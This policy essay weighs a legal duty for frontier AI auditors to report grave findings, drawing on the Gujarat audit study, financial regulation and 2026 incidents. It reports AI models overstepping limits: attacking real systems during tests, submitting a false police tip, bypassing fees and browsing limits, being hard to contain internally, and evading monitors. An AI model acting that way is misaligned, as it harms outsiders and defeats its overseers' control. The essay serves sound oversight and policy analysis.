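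Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they could not measure what each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee for himself or return it to the factory as a discount. Re-checks achieve less if the factory chooses the auditor, because auditors known for leniency still win work. The accuracy bonus probably helped by itself, since reported pollution jumped when it began in the second year, but no comparison group received the other three parts without it.

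Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors already sent their findings straight to the regulator, as advocates of a reporting duty want. This made little difference, because the findings were false and the regulator treated its review of them largely as a formality. The comparison with a duty to report grave findings is imperfect, since the Gujarat auditors were filing routine reports, not deciding whether to raise an alarm. But such a duty has the same basic limit, because a regulator can learn only what the auditor has honestly found. The reform made honest measurement affordable and dishonest measurement risky, and a legal duty to report does neither unless someone also checks what auditors missed.

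Re-checking is also harder for AI than for pollution. A second team can sample the same waste pipe ten days later, but a developer may have changed its model by then, so it would have to preserve the version that the first auditors tested. In the failed-filter case, a second team that repeated the same list of requests would miss any failures the list didn't cover, so it would need to try its own wordings.

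The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300, though both figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warn that the improvement might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in 2015, according to the research funder 3ie (2019). J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which factory. Factories still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price.

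### Who would still offer audits

A duty to report makes auditing more useful but also riskier for the auditor. A client may sue an auditor who reports it. The law can protect honest reports, but the auditor may still have to pay lawyers to show that the protection applies. If the auditor stays silent, people who are later harmed might argue that a warning would have saved them. No AI auditor has such a duty yet, so insurers have no past claims to help them price cover, and they may charge a lot or exclude the risk.

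These costs weigh more on small firms. If deciding whether to report one difficult finding took 60 hours of outside legal advice at $1,000 an hour, the $60,000 bill would be 2 per cent of a year's income for a firm that earns $3 million. A large firm can ask its own lawyers, as PwC's team did over London Capital & Finance, and can spread the cost of one mistake over thousands of audits.

Some audit firms will refuse the clients most likely to cause trouble. Where audits are compulsory, this could be useful, because a developer that no reputable auditor will accept has to improve or break the law. It could also leave the most dangerous developer with the least careful auditor. In the 2019 version of their study, Cowle and Rowe found that audit offices that issued many adverse opinions later had less risky clients, which suggests that some of the riskier ones had gone elsewhere.

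Strict rules do not have to drive auditors away. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, more auditors wanted to work under the new rules than the experiment could use, because the pay was good. This is only partly reassuring, because they faced no new legal liability.

Frontier AI already has very few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. If a duty persuaded even two or three such organisations to stop auditing, developers would have noticeably fewer auditors to choose from, and the public would lose some scrutiny of their models. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which could bring in more auditors, but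 they add that these protections must not leave a gap in which nobody is liable for harm.

### A few very large clients

Auditors in other fields limit how much of their income may come from one client, because a firm can't easily offend a client that provides half its income. Brundage and colleagues put the usual benchmark at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, and doubt that frontier AI auditors could stay below it.

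The arithmetic supports their doubt. The table shows how much other work a specialist firm would need to meet each limit if each of the six companies in the White House pledge paid an illustrative $1 million a year for its audit.

| Developers the firm audits | Share of fees from each, with no other work | Other work needed for a 15% limit | Other work needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $5.7 million | $9 million |
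| 2 | 50% | $4.7 million | $8 million |
| 3 | 33% | $3.7 million | $7 million |
| 6 | 17% | $0.7 million | $4 million |

Even a firm that audited all six developers would break both limits if it did no other work, and it would have no competitors. A firm of 12 people might audit two of the developers and earn another $1 million from banks and hospitals, with each developer providing a third of its income. If the firm reported the failed filter and the developer left, it might have to dismiss four people. A legal duty to report would give the firm an answer to the developer's complaints, but would not replace the lost income.

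A large accountancy firm would easily meet either limit, since $1 million is a tiny part of its income. A strict limit could therefore shift the market to general firms with less experience of testing models. It would also not prevent dependence inside the firm, because the partner in charge of a frontier developer's audit may have no other client as important. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on more work for companies outside frontier AI.

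Limiting fees also doesn't reduce evaluators' dependence on early access to models. Philanthropists fund part of today's evaluation work, but Brundage and colleagues warn that even evaluators who take no money from a developer may soften their conclusions to keep that access. In Gujarat, the researchers could pay auditors from a central fund instead of having the factory pay them, but such a fund can't give evaluators access to a company's unreleased model.

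One remedy is easier with so few developers, because a public body could appoint every auditor or carry out the most sensitive tests itself. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, mainly in the United States, and found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in industries with high risks and few large companies. They did not measure whether those audits were better, but they argue that an auditor appointed by a public body has a reason to do the work well, since it wants to be appointed again.

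### Who else could pay

In an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues list other ways to fund audits: payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, contributions from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, an industry levy, or a mix of these. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they recommend no single model because evidence is scarce, with a few exceptions such as Gujarat. Stein and colleagues prefer a mix of public money and industry fees.

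Insurers have reason to want accurate audits because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk that they cover. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion, and many of the dangers that worry governments fall in that range. An insurer might also prefer that its customer fix a problem quietly, because a report could lead to lawsuits against the customer.

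A levy avoids this problem, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small one could pay for many more auditors. But changing who pays achieves little if the developer still picks the auditor, because the auditor needs the developer to pick it again next year. A regulator could assign auditors for several years at a time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it certainly would with a frontier developer. During the assignment, the developer could not punish a report by hiring another auditor.

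Brundage and colleagues hoped for progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026. So far, the companies' pledge to the White House and the Illinois law both leave the hiring of auditors to the developer.

### When strictness is worth paying for

A duty to report could also make audits more valuable to honest clients. At present, an insurer who reads a favourable audit of a developer's safeguards can't tell whether the auditor found nothing wrong or was persuaded to leave something out. The report would be better evidence if the auditor risked its licence by hiding a grave danger. The insurer might then charge a lower premium, a hospital might be more willing to buy the system, and a developer with sound safeguards could recover more than the cost of the audit.

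Accounting provides some support for this. Cowle and Rowe summarise earlier research which found that share prices tend to rise when a company moves to one of the largest audit firms or to a specialist in its industry, and that companies with adverse opinions on their controls pay more to borrow. Investors evidently use what auditors tell them. Even in Gujarat's corrupted market, the economists found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

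But the higher borrowing costs that make a clean opinion valuable also give a weak company more reason to shop for one. Whether demand for strict auditors outweighs demand for lenient ones depends largely on whether outsiders can tell them apart. Cowle and Rowe's results suggest that, on average, demand for strictness has not outweighed demand for leniency among US accountants. Re-checking audits and publishing the results would help buyers tell strict auditors from lenient ones. Large customers who insisted on good audits would also help. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits and explicit insurance for AI risks when they buy frontier systems. A developer that wanted those contracts would then have a commercial reason to hire an auditor the buyer trusted.

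## Do the reasons for the duty in finance hold for AI developers?

The case for making bank auditors report serious findings to the supervisor rests on four facts. A bank's failure hurts people outside it, the supervisor sees only part of what goes on inside, an early warning is much more useful than a late one, and the supervisor can enforce the conditions of the bank's licence. Frontier developers also endanger outsiders, do much of their work out of sight and can cause harm quickly, but they hold no licence. The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for a similar duty on AI auditors, but less than they first seem to, because the developer often took weeks or months to discover what its model had done.

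### Comparing developers with banks

People harmed by an AI system may have had no dealings with its developer, whereas depositors, who can lose their savings through decisions they never saw, at least chose their bank. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository that programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

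The worst harm from AI would also be harder to repair than the worst harm from finance. Compensation returned some of what London Capital & Finance's investors had lost, but it could not undo a biological attack. However, supervisors have seen many banks fail and know roughly what a failure costs, while estimates of the most serious AI risks rest mostly on tests and argument. If those risks are real, protecting outsiders is a stronger reason for a duty in AI than in banking, but it will not persuade people who doubt them.

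Bank supervisors still learn things from auditors, even though they collect regular figures and can send in inspectors. Most authorities know far less about AI developers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Customers and independent researchers can't test a model that is never released.

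Some governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). But testing a model reveals little about what its developer's managers know.

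Early warning mattered at London Capital & Finance because the firm kept selling bonds for more than two years after its auditors became suspicious. An AI system can do damage much faster. The test runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted from about ten to 34 hours, so an annual audit report would have come too late to stop any of them. An urgent report would have helped only if the auditor had noticed the open internet connection before the test began.

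The comparison with finance is weakest on licensing. Frontier AI developers don't hold a licence, so a rule copied from the UK's would refer to one that doesn't exist, and an authority would have no licence to restrict when an auditor reports a serious finding.

An auditor's duty to report a company doesn't depend on the company having a licence. The SEC doesn't license US public companies, but it can investigate and sue them when an auditor reports them. Anthropic has listed its shares on the stock market, so the accountants who audit its books have this duty, but an auditor who examined its safeguards against biological weapons would not. The authority that receives the reports mainly needs the power to demand answers and stop a dangerous activity, which the proposed FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce.

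### What an outside auditor could have added in 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the cyberattacks and said they had minimal real-world impact.

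One of the forms was a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model reached a Philadelphia police site and wrote as someone who might know about the killing. Other forms were visa applications, a State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) for *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

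| What the model did | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| A test model submitted one visa application | May | Late September | 8 October |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
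| A test model submitted 19 more visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October |

The police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. But the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the warning to the police, so a duty to report could have shortened only the last nine. An auditor would have struggled to find the tip sooner. After the cyberattacks, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for similar incidents and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It published the results on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it discovered the tip. The search was for graver cases and may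 have passed over this one, but no visiting team could read even a small fraction of so many records.

An auditor could more easily have found the weakness that led to the tip. Anyone reviewing a plan to let a model use random websites could have asked what would stop it from submitting a real form. Anthropic has since added a validation step to such tests. The company would probably have accepted the same advice in June, and an auditor would hardly have thought the problem serious enough to report to a regulator. The false tip is therefore a good reason to have audits and to set deadlines for developers, but it does little to justify making auditors report their clients.

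The cyberattacks make a better case. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 records, missed the January incident. Anthropic found the overlooked records in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation, so outside scrutiny exposed a serious incident before METR had started reading the material.

Anthropic also changed its mind about how serious the first three incidents were. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way, and that Mythos 5 had ignored considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. An auditor might have reached this more worrying conclusion in July, and a duty to report would then have required it to tell an authority. But Anthropic's researchers reached it partly by re-running the models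 with altered evidence and studying their internal activity, so an auditor would have needed very deep access and several weeks.

METR has such access for this investigation. Its agreement initially runs for eight weeks and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but both sides must agree to any extension. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to depend on the company's goodwill.

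Outsiders can also help cause an incident. The same outside partner built all the tests in which the four incidents happened, and the open connection resulted from a misunderstanding between that partner and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A duty to report would have required the partner to report a fault in its own work.

The evidence may also mislead an auditor. When Anthropic tried new monitoring software on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's written reasoning led the software to treat the environment as simulated, and it raised no alarm. Human auditors who relied on the same reasoning could make the same mistake.

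The strongest argument for extending the duty concerns models that the public can't use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on more than two dozen sources who knew of the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees feared executives would put profit before safety. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

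If these accounts are right, an authority that waits for a release or an injury will learn of the danger too late, and anonymous sources give it little to act on. An auditor could interview the same employees, read the test results and find out whether a model had escaped its controls or whether a few worried people were generalising from a single week's problems. A duty to report would require the auditor to pass on a serious finding even if the executives preferred to handle it themselves. The auditor would still need permission to examine internal models, and employees' fears alone would not count as a finding.

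### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the accountants' duties to report are triggered by a breach of the law. A company that keeps using a model its own staff can barely control may not be breaking any law, so a rule copied from finance would miss much of what Mills describes. The FDA's rule for food certifiers shows that danger can trigger a duty instead. But then somebody has to decide how much danger is enough to require a report, and there is no accepted threshold for AI.

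In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. That month, Anthropic concluded that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both decisions may have been right, since the models and safeguards differed, but an auditor examining both companies would have had no common scale for judging them. Accountants also disagree about what is material, but they can draw on long practice and a set of figures.

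This seems to be the most serious objection to a duty. It is unfair to punish an auditor for failing to report a grave danger when competent people disagree about whether the danger was grave. But there is less disagreement about some findings, such as the failed-filter case, where few experts would defend the developer.

Developers can also narrow or cancel voluntary audits, including those in the six companies' accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord also covers internal controls and board oversight. Because developers can easily leave voluntary audits, there is good reason to make certain audits compulsory before attaching a reporting duty to them.

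The authority might be unable to use the reports it receives from auditors. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four qualities that a government body needs if developers are to report to it: security to protect the information, technical competence, the resources and legal power to respond, and independence. The paper describes this combination as something governments still have to build. An authority would need the same qualities to handle reports from auditors.

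A bank supervisor has inspectors, established powers and decades of experience with confidential reports. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, lacks at least some of these. After Anthropic's October disclosure, the task force announced that all AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models, and called this "not optional". But Curi and colleagues point out that it did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force formally adopted its charter only about a week after the announcement. Even the FCA, an established financial regulator, failed to act properly on warnings about London Capital & Finance.

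Security is a particular worry because a report may explain how to do something dangerous. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An agency that received reports on every frontier developer would collect many methods for defeating safeguards, which foreign spies would want. The auditor could often warn the agency without disclosing the method. In the failed-filter case, the agency needs to know that the filter fails, how often and since when, but it may not need the wording that defeats it.

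### When the government is not neutral

A bank supervisor rarely has a commercial dispute with a bank, but the US government is a customer of AI developers and, in Anthropic's case, an opponent in court. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces the dispute with Anthropic to the company's request for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused, cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026).

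Courts have disagreed about the government's conduct. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

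A safety auditor would examine that ability. An auditor might report that Anthropic could change a model's behaviour without proper checks, and the government could then use the report against the company in a dispute about weapons. One of the task force's co-chairs, Emil Michael, is a Pentagon undersecretary, so a report to the task force could easily reach the department Anthropic is fighting. A developer in this position has a legitimate reason to be careful about what it shows an auditor, even if it has no safety problems to hide.

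The opposite problem arises when the government depends on a developer. A department that had built a classified system around a model might not welcome a report that the model was unsafe, and could press other officials not to act on it. Both problems are reasons to choose a recipient that neither buys from developers nor punishes them for political disagreements. They are much weaker reasons to reject the duty itself, because the people a developer harms still need someone to receive the warning.

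### Who supports what

Few of the people involved have taken a clear public position on whether AI auditors should have a duty to report. They have said much more about audits in general and about reports from developers.

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom were working at Google DeepMind, want developers to tell governments about dangerous capabilities, near misses and actual harm. Under their proposal, independent auditors may help investigate a developer's report but do not alert the government themselves. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for auditors but do not propose a duty to report. Stein and colleagues would have public bodies carry out the most critical tests, which would reduce the need for private auditors to report.

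Auditors stand to profit from compulsory audits, but they also have some reason to fear new liability. The auditing institute AVERI praised the FRONTIER Act's auditing provisions only in general terms.

Developers have asked for regulation but not for this rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation and argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. However, Anthropic's policy proposal contains no exception that would let evaluators give confidential information to authorities, and the technology associations that opposed California's AB 1405 accepted only disclosures that the law compels.

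US officials are divided, or have changed their minds quickly. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Ten days later the task force told the same companies that reporting incidents was compulsory. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, have gone furthest by proposing to put a duty on the auditor.

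### Four alternatives

Governments could try to get the same warnings in other ways. The table applies each method to the failed filter, which the developer knows about and refuses to repair, and to the false police tip, which the developer reported once it knew.

| Arrangement | The failed filter | The false police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor has a right to report but no duty | The auditor may warn the authority, but the developer can press it not to. | It makes no difference unless an auditor finds the tip. |
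| Only the developer has a duty | The managers who refused to repair the filter also decide whether to report it. | A strict deadline could cut the nine days between discovery and warning. |
| Government runs the audits | Officials may find the fault themselves and need nobody's permission to pass it on. | Officials might spot the poorly controlled test, but probably not the tip. |
| Stronger whistleblower protection | An engineer who has known for two months can report it. | An employee could warn the police as soon as someone notices the tip. |
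| Auditor has a duty to report | The authority hears from the auditor even though the developer objects. | It makes no difference unless an auditor finds the tip. |

A right to report, without a duty to do so, suits findings that experts disagree about, because it lets a worried auditor go to the regulator without punishing one who judged the evidence differently. It may also deter fewer developers from voluntary audits. But the auditor may use the right late, as Price Waterhouse did over BCCI, or not at all.

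A reporting duty on the developer falls on the party that usually learns of an incident first. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This could encourage companies to report honest mistakes promptly. It gives managers who want to conceal a fault much less reason to report, since a company that says nothing may escape liability altogether.

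Government-run audits remove the client's influence over the auditor's income. Stein and colleagues recommend them mainly for safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internal workings, and would leave most audits of governance and security to private firms under public oversight. By their rough estimate, a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Under this division, officials would test the filter in the failed-filter case, but a private firm might well read the engineers' messages, so the question of whether that firm had to report them would remain. Government testers would also struggle to reassure a developer that was suing the government.

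Employees often learn of a danger first, and earlier research on corporate fraud found that they exposed more of it than auditors did. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic had warned that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." The researcher also said that developers kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Better legal protection might let such people warn an authority confidentially while keeping their jobs. But an employee may see only one part of the company, and an official may struggle to tell a well-founded warning from a personal grievance. The employee could tell an auditor with access to the whole company where to look, and the auditor could check the claim.

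## How could a reporting duty for AI auditors be written?

A workable duty would cover serious danger as well as breaches of the law, apply before the auditor is certain, and direct reports to one named office that can act on them. Each of these choices has drawbacks, and a bad choice on one point can undo a good one on another. Developers and auditors can create much of the duty by contract, without waiting for a statute. UK financial regulators already require such contracts for some reviews.

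### What triggers a report

The most familiar trigger for a reporting duty is a breach of the law. A developer has little reason to object when its auditor reports it for breaking a rule it already had to follow. But this trigger doesn't cover dangers that involve no breach. AI auditors are also often engineers, who may need a lawyer to tell them whether a finding is a breach.

Engineers can more easily recognise a breach of the developer's published safety policy, and the Illinois audits will check for one anyway. But developers write their own policies, and this trigger would soon lead them to promise less. An auditor would have to report a developer that promised to test every safeguard monthly and missed a month, while a competitor that promised only "appropriate" testing would run little risk of being reported. The trigger does less harm if it covers only breaches that make a serious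 danger more likely.

Danger itself can also trigger the duty, as in the US rule for food certifiers. Such a duty covers problems that lawmakers and policy writers did not foresee, but experts often disagree about what is dangerous. In 2023 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) proposed a similarly broad requirement that auditors consider reporting a matter in the public interest even if no law, regulation or ethical rule called for a report. It later removed this requirement as "not being proportionate to the risk faced", according to its *Re-Consultation on ISA (UK) 250 (Revised) and ISA (UK) 270 (Revised)* (2026).

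That decision is weaker evidence against a danger trigger for AI than it may seem. A bank that does something seriously harmful has usually broken one of its many rules, so the catch-all would have added little, but frontier developers have far fewer rules to break. Still, drafters could make the trigger less open-ended by listing examples, such as repeated failures of a safeguard against weapons or a model that has escaped its controls.

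Obstruction of the audit requires the least judgement to identify, because the auditor knows what it asked for and did not get. But developers rarely refuse outright, and an auditor may ask for more than it needs. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators work inside developers with much the same access as staff, and receive any further information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. Each refusal would then leave a record. A time limit on responses would cover developers that delay indefinitely without refusing.

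These triggers work best together. Several small findings can also add up to a reportable one, and the FRC's draft *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 270* (2026) tells auditors to consider them in combination. An AI auditor might think little of one missing log but worry if the logs were missing for every day a model had misbehaved.

### How sure the auditor must be

A low threshold produces more warnings and more false alarms. The following calculation uses invented rates to compare a duty to report when the auditor reasonably believes there "may be" a grave problem with a duty to report only when the auditor "has concluded" that there is one.

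Suppose auditors carry out 200 audits a year, and ten of them (5 per cent) involve a grave problem. The auditor suspects the problem in 80 per cent of those ten, but gathers enough evidence to reach a firm conclusion in only 40 per cent. In the other 190 audits, the auditor wrongly suspects a grave problem in 10 per cent and wrongly concludes that one exists in 1 per cent.

| | "May be" | "Has concluded" |
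|---|---|---|
| True reports | 8 | 4 |
| False alarms | 19 | 2 |
| Missed cases | 2 | 6 |
| Share of reports that are right | 30% | about 67% |

The lower threshold uncovers four more grave problems but also produces 17 more false alarms. It is worth using if missing a grave problem does more than about four times as much harm as a false alarm. If each false alarm cost the authority and the developer $300,000 in staff time and delays, the extra 17 would cost $5.1 million, or about $1.3 million for each extra problem found. That would be a low price for finding a problem with a safeguard against biological weapons, but a high one for finding a careless sentence in a safety policy.

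The number of extra false alarms the authority would receive for each extra true report depends heavily on how common grave problems are. It would be about 22 if 1 per cent of audits involved a grave problem, and fewer than one if 20 per cent did. Nobody knows the true rate for frontier developers, so a new law should require a review of the threshold after two or three years of reports.

The reliability of the evidence matters too. South African auditors seldom withdraw their reports, but AI tests are more open to dispute than tax records. The calculation also leaves out delay. An auditor may be suspicious for weeks before reaching a firm conclusion, and a client can do a lot of damage after the first suspicion, as London Capital & Finance did.

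A law could use both thresholds, "may be" for danger to life and "has concluded" for everything else. But the auditor would then have to decide which kind of danger it had found before knowing much about it, and the developer would always argue for the higher threshold. It may be simpler to use "may be" throughout and require reports only on very serious matters.

Auditors will also be unsure what a new authority considers serious. Under the FRC's draft, an auditor who finds a regulator's published guidance too imprecise should consider discussing it with the regulator. An AI authority could answer such questions without asking for the developer's name, and publish the answers as guidance for other auditors.

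### Who receives the report, and how soon

The FRC says reports should generally go to the authority with the legal power to act on them. In AI, one body may have that power and another the expertise. A government testing institute would understand a report about a failed filter but might be unable to order a repair, while an emergency agency might be able to order one but not understand the test.

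Sending the report to both would spread dangerous information and let each assume that the other was dealing with it. UK auditors with a matter for two regulators must consider reporting to each separately, and can't rely on one regulator to tell the other. That is reasonable for a large accountancy firm, but a 12-person AI audit firm would do better with a single recipient that has to forward the report. The law should also name a substitute recipient for cases where the usual one buys from the developer or is fighting it in court.

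It helps if the duty names the exact office that must receive reports. The US rule for accountants names the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, and in the text that FindLaw reproduces, a report is on time only if that office receives it by the deadline.

A deadline of "as soon as practicable" can fit the circumstances but gives a reluctant auditor an excuse to delay. A fixed number of hours is easier to enforce, but the auditor may put off the event that starts the clock. The 72-hour rule in the proposed FRONTIER Act and the one-day steps in section 10A both have this weakness, because they begin only after the auditor has reached a formal conclusion. The clock should start when the auditor first holds the belief that triggers the duty. It should also start if a junior tester knew enough and the firm was slow to pass the information up.

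An early deadline leaves little time to write a careful report. An older UK standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 250 Section B* (2009), let auditors report orally first, as long as they made a written record at the time and then confirmed the matter in writing. An AI auditor could likewise phone the regulator within a day about an urgent danger and send the evidence within a week.

### When the client hears first

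Most auditors would reasonably want to talk to the client before reporting a serious finding, because they may have misread a test or not know about a second safeguard. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without being able to put undue pressure on the auditor's conclusions.

The notice also gives a dishonest developer time to delete logs, replace the model under test or ask a court to enforce the confidentiality agreement. The auditor should therefore skip the notice when it doubts the managers' honesty. In that situation, the FRC draft says the auditor should also withhold the copy of the report that managers would otherwise receive. An AI law also needs an exception for urgent danger, because even honest managers may need two days to answer. In an urgent case, the auditor could call the developer and the authority on the same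 afternoon.

The harder question is whether auditors should still have to report a fault once the developer has repaired it. In March 2026, METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe how METR found that changing a single setting caused the monitoring system to misclassify the agents' activity, which made monitoring much less likely. If nobody has exploited such a fault and the developer repairs it promptly, a compulsory report would achieve little and might discourage other developers from inviting evaluators.

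The FRC's draft sensibly treats a minor breach as not normally reportable if it appears isolated and the client has corrected it and, if appropriate, reported it. An auditor should still report a grave matter that the developer has fixed, and describe the fix in the report, because the authority may want to know whether other developers have the same fault.

### Keeping dangerous details safe

A full report would be convincing, but anyone who stole it could learn how to defeat the safeguard. A summary is safer, but the authority may be unable to judge the finding from it. The auditor could send a summary and leave the evidence on the developer's premises for officials to inspect. The auditor could also keep a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them before the inspection.

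Security rules for auditors can also defeat the duty unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work on company-managed devices and that developers screen material before it leaves the premises. These are reasonable ways to protect model weights and trade secrets, but a developer that screened everything would read the auditor's report before the authority did and could hold it back on security grounds. The law would have to exempt the report from screening and, in return, forbid the auditor from including instructions for causing harm.

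The authority must also keep any secrets in the reports confidential. US law already exempts accountants' reports from freedom of information requests. An AI law should do the same for safety reports, and should stop other government departments from using them in contract disputes with the developer.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate silence

Under a "may be" threshold, most reports could turn out to be wrong, so the law must protect auditors who make reasonable mistakes. UK law already protects auditors who act in good faith, though according to the FRC draft, malice removes the protection.

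An AI law should protect the audit firm, its staff and its subcontractors from claims for breach of contract, misuse of trade secrets and defamation. If it protected only reports that the duty strictly required, an auditor would risk a lawsuit whenever it misjudged the threshold, so it would wait until it was sure before reporting. But auditors could make reckless accusations without being sued if the law protected every report. Protecting reports made in good faith and on reasonable grounds is a fair middle position, although a developer could still make the auditor spend money proving both.

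Penalties for not reporting must be large enough to outweigh the client's fees. But if the law punished every wrong decision not to report, auditors would protect themselves by reporting everything. In the example above, the authority would receive 200 reports a year, 190 of them false alarms, and might overlook the ten that mattered.

Penalties would be better aimed at auditors that never properly decided whether to report. The FRC's draft requires auditors to record the facts and their reasons whether or not they report, and warns that they may later be asked what they knew and what they ought to have concluded. An AI law could excuse a reasoned decision that proved wrong, and reserve suspension and heavy fines for auditors that hid a finding or kept no record. Auditors might then write self-serving memos, so inspectors would need to read a random sample of files.

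The FRC estimates that its revised reporting standard would add only one hour of work to each audit it covers, because most of the requirements already exist. AI auditors would need much longer, at least in the first few years.

### What the authority must do

UK auditors ask the regulator to confirm that it has received their report, but an official could still file the report without reading it. The law could require the authority to decide, within perhaps three days for urgent matters and 30 for others, whether to close the case, ask for more information or order the developer to act. The authority would record its reasons and tell the auditor the outcome. A duty to investigate every report would go too far, because it would tie up scarce experts on false alarms.

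The FRC's draft notes that, where the law permits, a regulator may also alert an auditor to something that could affect its work. An authority that had heard about the same weakness at two developers could ask a third developer's auditor to look for it. The authority should also publish yearly counts of reports, false alarms and orders, without names, so that outsiders can tell whether the reporting threshold is working.

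### Creating the duty by contract

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act lets UK regulators demand a review of a financial firm by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, the FCA used this power 31 times that year. The firm under review appointed the reviewer in 26 of those cases, but the FCA must approve the firm's choice (FCA, *Skilled person reviews*). The FCA sets the scope and the firm pays. Reviews completed that year cost an average of £2.5 million.

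Most of these reviewers therefore work for, and send their bills to, the company they are examining, much as AI auditors do. The FCA deals with this partly by dictating terms in the contract between them. Under the FCA's *SUP 5.5 Duties of firms* (2016), the contract must do the following:

- It obliges and allows the reviewer to cooperate with the FCA and to tell it about certain serious matters, both during the review and afterwards. These match the first three circumstances in *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Auditors) Regulations 2001*, including the low "may be" threshold.
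- It waives any duty of confidentiality that might prevent the reviewer from doing so.
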